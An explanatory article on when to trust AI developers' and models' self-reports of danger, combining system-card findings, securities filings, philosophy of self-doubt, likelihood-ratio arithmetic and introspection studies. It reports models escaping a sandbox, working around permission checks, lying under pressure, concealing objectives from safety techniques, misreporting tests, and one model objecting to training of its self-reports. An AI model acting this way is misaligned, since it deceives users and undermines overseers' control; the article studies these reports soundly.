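# Self-reports of danger by AI developers and AI models: when to believe them

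## What is a self-report of danger, and who makes it?

A self-report of danger is a statement by the developer of an AI system, or by the system itself, that the system is dangerous, unreliable or badly behaved. AI companies publish such statements when they release models, and chatbots produce them in ordinary conversation. Users, investors and regulators rely heavily on them because much of the testing happens inside the companies.

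Two cases from 2026 show the range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable language model, announced that the model would not be released to the general public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Some months later, Anthropic ran automated interviews with a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, about how it regarded its own circumstances. Its answers were mildly positive, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it often added that it might be answering positively only because of its training, in effect telling the interviewer not to rely on its answers. A more everyday example is a chatbot's reply about a drug dose that ends with advice to ask a pharmacist.

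A developer self-report is a company's statement about its own model, such as Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview. A model self-report is text in which a model describes its own abilities, tendencies, confidence or past conduct, such as the text Mythos 5.1 produced about itself. It helps to separate the two because a company has staff who ran the tests and a product to sell, while a model has neither, and its statements come out of a training process that the company controls.

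A self-report by a developer or a model can be a warning, which is a reason to rely on the system less, or a reassurance, which is a reason to rely on it more. Anthropic issued one of each about Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), claims the best scores of any model to date on the company's main test of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits what its developer intends. The *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests of any model compared when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on a computer, without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

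### What developers publish

A system card is a document in which a developer reports the tests, risks and limits of a model it is releasing or withholding. The card for Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages and covers topics from help with chemical weapons to the model's apparent welfare. On a separate schedule, Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together.

Other developers write less than Anthropic. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mention tests without giving the results. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's cards "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. A reader who judges companies by how many faults they report will therefore tend to rank the company that discloses the most as the most dangerous.

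A developer's document can also contain text written by others. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, drafted the summary of its own evaluation for the Opus 5.5 card. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section for Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

Some statements in a card are threshold designations, which report whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns novel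 weapons, if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists whom a project to make such weapons would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 past CB-1 but short of CB-2.

A designation involves a good deal of judgement, even though it looks like a measurement. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Some pages later, the company finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and explains that it has treated earlier models conservatively, as if they did. From the test results, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The developer also sets the thresholds and can change them. The August risk report has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets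 out these thresholds, Anthropic also moved away from a commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now pairs its own plans with recommendations for the whole industry.

An incident disclosure is an account of something that has already happened. It may take up only a line or two in a card, as when an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the severity as low. A disclosure may also be a public announcement. Common Dreams recounts that Anthropic disclosed it had thwarted a large cyberattack that ran without much human intervention. A disclosure like this can also make the company look good, because it credits the company with stopping the attack.

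Securities filings are different because the law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". She also notes Anthropic's statement that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The filing is written for shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*,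 objects that the rest of the public gets very little.

### What models produce

Models' self-reports are shorter than developers' and appear within other text. The most common kind is probably the disclaimer, a general caution such as advice to see a doctor. A stated confidence is how sure the model says it is of one answer ("I'm about 70 per cent sure"). An admission is about something the model has done, as when a coding assistant reports that it never ran the tests it had claimed to pass. A model can also describe its own tendencies, such as being inclined to agree with whoever is asking.

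Refusals are harder to classify, because "I can't help with that" may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it was trained to decline. Sometimes the refusal doesn't come from the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model does) but different safeguards. Classifiers that screen Fable's traffic block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Such a block is evidence of Anthropic's policy, not of the model's view of itself.

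### Four kinds of claim

What a self-report is about matters as well as who makes it. Four kinds of claim recur in these documents, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. The Mythos 5.1 card includes examples of all four.

A *capability* claim is about what a model can do. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can design the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable. Biology experts who probed the model for dangerous help gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert. A model that refuses a task scores badly on it even if it could do it, so Anthropic took several of these scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards.

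A *propensity* claim describes what a model tends to do. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, in that it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless. Such claims should include the conditions under which the behavior appeared. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared "more willing to manipulate or deceive other participants" than earlier models. Anthropic found this in certain test environments, when the prompt told the model to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly.

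A *correctness* claim is about whether an answer is right. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it had to answer from memory, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A developer can report rates like these but, unlike the model, cannot comment on the answer a user has just received. Model self-reports might therefore be worth having even if every developer were perfectly candid.

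A *safeguard* claim concerns the barriers around the model. Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a technique that gets past the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked for one. The statement covers only Fable, even though Mythos has the same weights.

Claims about how well a model behaves are easy to confuse with claims about how much danger it poses. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic as saying both that the model is its best-aligned release "by a significant margin" and that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any release so far. Both can be true. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each lapse does ten times the damage because the model is more capable. The expected harm is then five times as great.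 Good behaviour can even increase the risk, because people may rely on the model more. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic explains that the model's reliability led the company to use it more broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human interaction.

### Danger as a sign of competence

A warning about a model's capabilities is also a kind of praise. A developer who reports that a model can find unknown flaws in major operating systems, and exploit them without help, is also reporting that it is remarkably good at security work. Anthropic acknowledged that the capabilities that made Mythos Preview valuable for defence could also speed up attacks if everyone had access. Someone who believes the report has reason to consider the model less safe but to trust it more as a tool. Thezvi writes that safety tests at the frontier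 are often also "credible indications of capability".

Reassurances, by contrast, make a model look less capable. To explain why Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, Anthropic lists weak novel ideation, poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. These weaknesses ease concern about weapons, but they also make the model less appealing as a research assistant.

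A filing can present the same ability as both a plan and a hazard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi takes the core of Anthropic's business plan to be "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the matching risk factor, that models could pass on flaws to later models in ways that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

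Warnings about propensity, correctness and safeguards flatter the product much less than warnings about capability, since few customers want a dishonest assistant or weak safeguards. They can still flatter it somewhat, as when Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks because it was trying to complete the user's task, and that it had no independent goal. Critics who call developers' warnings advertising start from the fact that a warning can also promote the product, but that fact alone doesn't show that they are right.

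### How a model comes to talk about itself

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot produces its reply by making many such predictions in a row, including when the reply contains the word "I".

Part of what a model says about itself comes from text about AI. The training data for Mythos 5.1 included publicly available text from the internet, up to June 2026, and text that other models had generated. People write a lot online about what chatbots get wrong and about machines that turn on their makers. A model can learn from this how an AI system is supposed to describe itself, so its self-description may not rest on firsthand knowledge.

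The developer then trains the model further. Anthropic says that at this stage it aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants the model to behave. This training favours some ways of speaking over others. If hedged answers earn reward, the model will hedge, whether or not it has any internal state that corresponds to doubt. Mythos 5.1's remark about its positive answers describes this process, but the same training could have produced that remark too. Anthropic found the model's self-rated sentiment highly consistent across repeated interviews, but a trained habit would be just as consistent as an accurate report.

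A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous help found that it told them practical obstacles to a plan were not an issue, then readily revised the plan when they challenged it. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, thezvi argues that what models write about their inner lives depends so much on context that nobody should expect an answer to stay the same when the context changes. He worries in particular that Anthropic may mistake how a model behaves in an interview that is fairly obviously about welfare for what the model is really like.

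None of this requires the model to look inward, but it doesn't rule that out. An internal state that tracks a likely error might also drive the words "I'm not sure", and experiments can test for this. But it does affect whether a developer's warning and its model's warning count as separate evidence. If Anthropic warns that Claude makes mistakes and also trained Claude to say so, Claude's warning adds little to the company's. The dependence is only partial, since developers do not write a model's replies line by line. For instance, Mythos 5.1 most consistently states that it would not consent to training that shapes its reports about itself. A company is unlikely to script that statement, though the model could have learned it from science fiction.

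### What "trusting" can mean

Trusting a self-report can mean accepting that the particular statement is true. But people also talk about trusting a system, which means relying on it by acting on its output or giving it access to their files, and about trusting a company, which means believing that its account of its tests and motives is honest. Trust of one kind can be a reason to withhold another. Someone who believes Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview should therefore be slower to let the model work unsupervised. A user who believes a chatbot's "I may be wrong about this" should set that answer aside, but may reasonably rely more on the chatbot's other answers if it tends to flag the bad ones.

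People can also believe a company on one topic and doubt it on another. thezvi rejects the suggestion that Anthropic used its filing to hide a weak quarter, but he thinks the company downplays the danger "quite a lot". David Hsu, a Wharton School professor quoted by CBS News, takes the warnings at face value but objects that Anthropic is asking investors to fund the race anyway.

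## Why believe a source that says it cannot be relied on?

Suppose a chatbot gives a user the dose of a medicine and adds that nobody should rely on its answers. The user takes the warning seriously because the chatbot has mostly been right before. But the warning is also one of the chatbot's answers, so accepting it seems to remove the reason for accepting it. If the user then ignores the warning, the chatbot's good record is again a reason to believe the warning.

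The circularity arises only if the user has to decide whether to trust the chatbot before deciding what to make of its warning. People don't treat most evidence that way. A driver who hears a rattle in the engine only needs to know whether engines rattle more often when something is wrong. A user can likewise ask whether chatbots give such warnings more often when they are unreliable, which resolves most of the puzzle.

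### How the puzzle differs from the liar paradox

The puzzle looks like the liar paradox, in which a sentence asserts its own falsity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) uses a sentence named FLiar, which reads "FLiar is false". If FLiar is true, then it is false, because that is what it states, and if it is false, then what it states is correct, so it is true.

"My answers are unreliable" is different because unreliable sources are sometimes right. A chatbot's statement that it often gets doses wrong is true if it gets four in ten wrong and false if it gets nearly all of them right, with no contradiction in either case.

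A statement of this sort can still be paradoxical in unlucky circumstances. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) imagined that Jones says most of Nixon's statements about Watergate are false. Normally anyone could check this by counting Nixon's true and false statements. But suppose that Nixon's statements about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, except for one more, "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true", and that Jones has said nothing else about Watergate. Jones's statement is then true if and only if it is false. Kripke concluded that we cannot identify paradoxical sentences from their wording alone, because whether a sentence is paradoxical depends on the facts.

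The same can happen with a chatbot. Suppose it makes ten factual statements in a conversation and then an eleventh, "Most of my statements here are false". The eleventh is true if six or more of the ten are false, and false if four or fewer are. It is paradoxical only if exactly five are false. A user worried about the warning is very unlikely to be facing that case, and can check the ten statements to find out.

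Limiting the scope of the warning removes even this risk. "My dosage figures are unreliable" is not a dosage figure, so the warning doesn't apply to itself. A user can accept it, disregard the dose and still believe what the chatbot said about side effects. Similarly, Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline weakens confidence in the company's alignment results but is not one of them.

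The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* draws a similar contrast between Socrates and Descartes. Socrates was sure that he didn't know what virtue was, but he still trusted his methods of inquiry and many of his other beliefs, such as that virtue benefits the soul, so he had plenty to reason from. Descartes doubted the senses themselves, and so every belief that came from them. "I am unreliable about everything" is closer to Descartes' doubt, and a user can do little with it except look for another source.

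It is still odd for a source to doubt its own reliability and keep making claims as confidently as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who says that there is a cat in the distance and that she is severely near-sighted. Both statements may be true, and a bystander could make both without sounding odd. But if she is relying on her eyesight, her near-sightedness should already have made her less sure about the cat. Similarly, a chatbot can't consistently give a 99% chance to the dose being 500 mg and more than a 5% chance to being confidently wrong about it, since the first figure leaves only a 1% chance of error.

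That inconsistency is a fault in the source. A user can consistently believe that the chatbot is 99% sure and that it has a 30% chance of being wrong. Much of the philosophical literature on self-doubt is about how a thinker can rationally judge its own judgement to be bad. A user judging a chatbot has an easier task, because they can use other evidence.

### Does the warning win either way?

A tempting shortcut is to distrust the source without knowing whether its warning is true. The reasoning is that the source is unreliable if the warning is true, and that a false warning also shows it is unreliable, because it has said something false.

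The first half of the argument is fine. The second half proves only that the source has made one mistake, about itself. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 dosage questions, gets 998 right, and then warns that its dosage figures are unreliable. The warning is false, which shows that the chatbot assesses its own figures poorly, but it is still an excellent source of them. Counting the warning as another error changes its record from 998 right out of 1,000 to 998 out of 1,001.

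Kripke retells an anecdote that illustrates the same point. Bertrand Russell is said to have asked his fellow philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth. Moore said no, and Russell considered this the only falsehood Moore had ever told. Kripke objects that if everything else Moore said was true, the answer was paradoxical, not merely false. Either way, it gave Russell no reason to doubt what Moore said on other subjects.

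The shortcut does show that nobody should treat the source as infallible, but few users needed to be persuaded of that. It would also make users distrust every adviser who admits to weaknesses but not those who admit to none, so they would trust a reckless doctor more than a cautious one.

How a source is unreliable also matters. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga 2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. If a chatbot gets half of its yes-or-no questions right, its answers are no better than coin tosses and the user should ignore them. If it gets only a tenth right, the user should believe the opposite of what it says and will be right nine times in ten. "I am unreliable" could describe either chatbot, so it doesn't tell the user whether to ignore the answers or reverse them.

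Egan and Elga argue that a rational thinker can count itself as mistaken about a given subject only up to a point. Someone who believes that a dose is 500 mg, and also that their belief about the dose is false, holds two beliefs that can't both be true. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that real people, who are not perfectly consistent to begin with, can sometimes become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. This dispute is about what thinkers may believe of themselves, so it doesn't prevent an outsider from calling a source anti-reliable when the source's record shows it.

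### Sources that rate themselves

David Lewis and Adam Elga both studied a closely related question, whether a method of forming beliefs can recommend against itself. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis looked for a good inductive method, meaning a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. Such a method can estimate quantities such as the speed of a racehorse, and it can also estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival.

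An immodest method is one that recommends itself, which is little reason to trust it. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But he thinks a lack of immodesty is a serious defect. If someone trusts a method completely, and it estimates that a rival is more accurate, they have to switch to the rival. If the rival in turn recommends a third method, they have to switch again, and they can stop only at a method that recommends itself. Lewis therefore calls immodesty "a necessary condition for stable trust".

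He then asked how many methods pass this test, and took as his candidates a family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method in the family predicts what the next object will be like by adding some imaginary observations to the real ones. If a sample of *s* objects contains *s<sub>i</sub>* of kind *i*, and there are *k* kinds in all, the estimated chance that the next object is of kind *i* is

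(*s<sub>i</sub>* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ),

where λ is the number of imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds. A larger λ makes the method more cautious. Suppose there are two kinds, black and white, and the only object seen so far is black. With λ = 2, the chance that the next one is black is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. With λ = 0, it is 1/1, which is certainty from a single case.

Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest (recommends itself) on any given sample. When the sample is empty or all of one kind, that method is the one with λ = 0, which becomes certain on little or no evidence. Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy. Critics soon argued that he had set up the calculation wrongly, and that after correction every method in the family recommends itself. On either result,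 a source's recommendation of itself is poor evidence that it is reliable.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, develops Lewis's analogy of consumer magazines that rate one another. Suppose *Consumer Reports* advises readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow *Smart Shopper*, which advises them to buy only toaster Y. The advice in *Consumer Reports* is then inconsistent, because following all of it would mean buying only X and only Y. Elga argues that any fundamental method, meaning one that no other method governs or evaluates, likewise can't consistently recommend a rival. He thinks it can't even recommend becoming partly unsure of itself, since a change in confidence changes how one responds to later evidence, and that can amount to adopting a rival method.

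If a chatbot gives a dose and then advises the user to ask a pharmacist instead, Lewis's argument implies that the user can't keep trusting the chatbot completely, because someone who did would go to the pharmacist. Elga's argument implies that the chatbot's advice is inconsistent if the pharmacist would give a different dose and the user is meant to follow both the chatbot's dose and its referral.

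Neither argument implies that the user should ignore the warning. Both concern methods that we have no higher standard to judge them by, whereas a user can usually judge a chatbot by other means, such as its past answers, other people's tests and the label on the packet. That user can treat the dose as provisional and the referral as the real advice, which resolves the conflict. People also rarely trust anything completely. A user who trusted the chatbot moderately can trust it a little less and still learn something from the warning.

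An example from Elga helps explain why self-criticism and self-praise have different value. He imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors could fairly reply that they had no choice, since they can't present their recommendations as good while claiming that contrary ones are better. That clears them of bias, but it also means that readers learn nothing from the rating, because the magazine would have published it whether or not it was the best. Nothing forces a source to criticise itself, so a reader may learn something when it does.

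### How much a warning should change someone's mind

How much a reader learns from the warning depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often sources issue the warning when it is true divided by how often they issue it when it is false. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe for some purpose and the rest are safe. Before hearing from a particular system, a user should put the chance that it is unsafe at 20%.

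Now suppose that half of the unsafe systems warn about themselves but only 5% of the safe ones do. Then 100 unsafe systems and 40 safe ones warn, so a warning raises the chance that a system is unsafe from 20% to 71%. The other 860 systems are silent, and 100 of them are unsafe, so silence lowers the chance to 12%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a system is unsafe start at 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 5%, or 10. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 10 to 4, which is a probability of 71%.

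Warnings lose most of their value if safe systems issue them much more freely, even if unsafe systems behave as before. Suppose that 40% of safe systems warn, perhaps because their developers reward caution. The safe systems now issue 320 warnings and the unsafe ones still issue 100, so only 24% of the warnings come from unsafe systems. A system that gives no warning has a 17% chance of being unsafe.

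| Unsafe systems that warn | Safe systems that warn | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance unsafe after a warning | Chance unsafe after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% | 17% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% | no system is silent |
| 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 8% | 24% |

A disclaimer that appears under every answer has a ratio of 1, so the user, who started at 20%, stays there. Elga, discussing advisers who disagree, makes the general point that hearing an opinion should have no effect on someone who knew for certain in advance what it would be. This also applies to repeated warnings. If a system has a ratio of 10, its first warning moves the user from 20% to 71%. A user who counts a second warning as independent will then go to 96%, but should stay at 71% if the system was bound to repeat itself.

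In the last row of the table, a warning is evidence that a system is safer. This could happen if careful developers build safer systems than careless ones and also disclose more about them. Whether the AI industry is like this is an empirical question.

The calculation doesn't require the source to be honest or generally reliable, so the reasoning isn't circular. The user only needs to know how warnings correlate with faults. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is told that he has unwittingly taken a hallucinogenic drug. This gives him some reason to doubt his own judgement, but he may go on trusting it if the speaker is a known practical joker with a smirk on his face. A joker would say it whether or not it was true, so the ratio is close to 1.

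The two rates used above are invented, and for most AI systems nobody has measured anything like them. Measuring them requires cases in which someone has compared a system's warnings with what turned out to be true, because relying on the system's own word would be circular. The rates probably also vary with the subject, so a model whose warnings about arithmetic are informative may produce worthless ones about its motives. If models tend to describe themselves too favourably, as some experiments suggest, an unflattering remark is rarer and may be stronger evidence.

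A believable warning also makes a user more responsive to other evidence. In an example from Egan and Elga, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a teacher learns that his memory is getting worse and lowers his confidence that a certain student is called Sarah from 99% to 90%. Then he hears someone call her Kate. Suppose that hearing this is 20 times as likely if her name is not Sarah. His confidence then drops from 90% to 31%, whereas if he had stayed at 99%, it would have dropped only to 83%. A user who has become less sure of a dose that a chatbot gave will likewise give more weight to a packet that shows a different figure.

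### When to check

A user rarely has to decide whether a system is unsafe. The practical question is whether to check its work, and the answer depends on the cost of checking as well as on the chance of harm. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of harm > cost of checking / loss that the check would avoid.

If a check costs $10 and would avoid a loss of $50, the threshold for checking is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe. In the example, the chance before any warning is also 20%, so a user who knows nothing more has no reason to prefer either option. When safe systems rarely warn, the user should check after a warning (71%) but needn't after silence (12%). The same is true when safe systems warn 40% of the time, because the chance is 24% after a warning and 17% after silence.

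The two kinds of warning lead to the same actions but save different amounts of money. Checking all 1,000 systems would cost $10,000. Checking none would also cost $10,000, because each of the 200 unsafe systems would cause a $50 loss. If safe systems rarely warn, the user checks 140 systems for $1,400 and loses $5,000 on the 100 unsafe systems that did not warn. The total is $6,400, a saving of $3,600. If safe systems often warn, the user checks 420 systems for $4,200 and still loses the $5,000. The total is then $9,200, a saving of $800.

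With other thresholds, the weak warning makes no difference. At 30%, the user shouldn't check in either case, since 24% and 17% are both too low. At 10%, the user should check in both cases, including even the systems that give no warning in the better case, where the chance of harm is still 12%. When a mistake would be very serious, the lack of a warning is not enough to justify skipping the check.

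This is why a standard disclaimer can be good advice even though it is useless as evidence. A wrong dose can do great harm and calling a pharmacist takes little effort, so even a small chance of error justifies a call, and the user should probably make one. That was true before the chatbot suggested it. The disclaimer reminds the user of the stakes but contains no information about whether this particular dose is wrong.

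The rule counts only the loss that the check would avoid. If checking catches only half of the faults, it avoids an average of $25 per fault instead of $50, so the threshold rises to 40%. A 24% chance of harm then no longer justifies the check, but a 71% chance still does.

### Statements against interest

Courts face a similar problem, because they must often decide whether to rely on the words of someone they can't question. US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable as a witness. The statement must have been so contrary to the speaker's financial or property interests, or so likely to expose the speaker to civil or criminal liability or to defeat the speaker's claim against someone else, that a reasonable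 person in that position would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, if the statement tends to expose the speaker to criminal liability, other circumstances must also clearly indicate that it is trustworthy.

The rule implicitly relies on likelihood ratios. People seldom admit to debts they don't owe, so such an admission is probably true. The speaker's general honesty hardly matters, so even a habitual liar is quite believable when he admits to owing money.

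In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court read the hearsay exception for statements against interest narrowly. The exception covers the parts of a statement that incriminate the speaker, but not the parts around them, such as a passage that blames someone else. Readers of system cards could separate admissions from explanations in the same way. When Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around permission checks, the admission goes against the company's interest. The explanation that the model was only trying to finish the user's task does not, so it needs separate evidence.

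The legal reasoning fits AI imperfectly in other ways. Some admissions do a company little harm, and some may even help sell its product. A company that files to sell shares can also be sued for omitting a risk, so listing many risks partly protects it. The reasoning fits a model even less well, because a model has no property to lose and can't be imprisoned. If its developer rewarded it for admitting faults, it can easily produce such admissions, and the legal reasoning gives no grounds for believing them.

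People sometimes confess falsely even when the stakes for them are enormous. In 1990, juries convicted five teenagers, four of whom had confessed on video, over an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. A court threw out the convictions in 2002, after another man confessed and DNA evidence tied him to the crime. Confessing was plainly against the teenagers' long-term interests, but after hours of interrogation, a confession can look like the quickest way to make the questioning stop. Other people confess to protect someone or to get attention, and some come to believe they did it.

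Pressure makes innocent people more likely to confess, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a confession. A user can put similar pressure on a chatbot by repeatedly asking whether it is hiding something. If a safe model confesses under this pressure about as readily as an unsafe one, the confession is very weak evidence, however dramatic it sounds. An unprompted admission is better evidence, especially if it includes a detail that can be checked. For example, if a coding assistant volunteers that it skipped a particular test, the user can check the log. The detail counts for much less if it was already in the user's question, just as a suspect's knowledge of the crime scene counts for little if the police supplied it during the interrogation.

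## Can a model say how it will behave?

Researchers can test a model's account of its own tendencies by asking how often it would do something in a given situation, then putting it in that situation many times and counting how often it does. Comparing the two provides the data needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. But a model can predict its behavior correctly without any self-knowledge. For example, a chatbot that predicts it will sometimes give in to a user who is wrong is probably right, and anyone who has read about chatbots could have predicted the same thing.

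The harder question is whether a model knows anything about itself that a well-informed outsider doesn't. Researchers call such knowledge privileged access.

### Early evidence for self-knowledge

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues devised a test of privileged access. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further on specialised examples) to predict features of its own answers, then trained another model on the same examples to predict those features of the original's answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that because both models learned from the same evidence, the original should predict itself better only if it also draws on information inside itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that Binder's models did predict themselves better.

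In experiments at Anthropic, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected the pattern of activity that represents a known concept into a model and measured how the model's reports about itself changed. The experimenter knows which concept was injected and can check the reports against it, whereas conversation alone can't separate introspection from invention. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 flagged the injected concept on about 20% of trials, and less sophisticated models did much worse.

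Macar and co-workers followed this up in models whose weights anyone can download. Those models also detected injections at modest rates, and they never reported one that wasn't there. In this setting, a model's report of an injection is strong evidence that one occurred, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that none did. But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that something unusual has happened even when they can't reliably identify what it was.

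All of this concerns a model's next answer or its internal activity at one moment, but someone who asks whether an assistant would lie under pressure wants to know how it would behave across many situations.

### Forecasts compared with behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested that broader question on six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), from six labs in all. Each frontier model was tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made twelve entries. The nine tests covered demographic bias, giving in to a mistaken user, picking wrong answers to earn points, lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to a human, and blackmail or similar acts by an AI agent under threat. One test of plain knowledge served as a comparison.

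In the test of sycophancy (giving in to the user), for example, the model answers multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. For each subject, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer, and they asked the model to forecast that rate. They scored the forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates.

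Correlation runs from −1 to +1 and shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose a model gives in 10% of the time in physics, 30% in history and 50% in law. Forecasts of 0%, 10% and 20% would have a correlation of +1 because they rise in step with the actual rates, even though all are too low. Forecasts of 20%, 10% and 0% would have a correlation of −1. Blandfort and Pawar assigned a zero when a model forecast the same figure for every subject, since that gives no ordering.

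Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, forecast that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. When it could see the exact questions, its forecasts had a correlation of +0.20 with its actual behaviour. The other models' measured rates, averaged for each subject, predicted Llama's behaviour better, at +0.37.

The averages over all models and tests follow the same pattern.

| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
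|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, with its own record on similar cases | +0.19 |
| A different model, with that same record | +0.28 |
| The model, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, with the exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Other models, with the exact questions, asked about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

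### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

The correlation of +0.24 is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, and it is poor evidence that models know themselves even a little. When Blandfort and Pawar kept the test questions the same but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the forecasts were at least as good as those the models made about themselves. Similarly, an employee who expects to make more mistakes late on a Friday is probably right, but her forecast would fit her colleagues just as well.

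The +0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several models, which cancels out some of the errors. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. Answers correlated at +0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at +0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a difference of 0.02.

Models also showed no sign of privileged access when given their own records. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Sonnet might be a better analyst, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

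A null result means little if all models behave alike, because there are then no individual differences for self-reports to predict. On the knowledge test, models mostly find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the measurable variation is specific to a model. On the airline test, about 97% is model-specific, yet direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at only +0.01. That comparison covers only seven kinds of situation per model, and even a model shown the exact test material sees only the start of a long conversation. The short tests give cleaner evidence because the model can see everything that matters.

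The study also shows how easily a false positive can arise. In the data that Blandfort and Pawar used to tune their methods, models seemed to have self-knowledge on two tests. This apparent self-knowledge disappeared when the researchers scored a separate set of cases. They had written down thirteen predictions before that scoring, of which nine held, one held in part and three failed.

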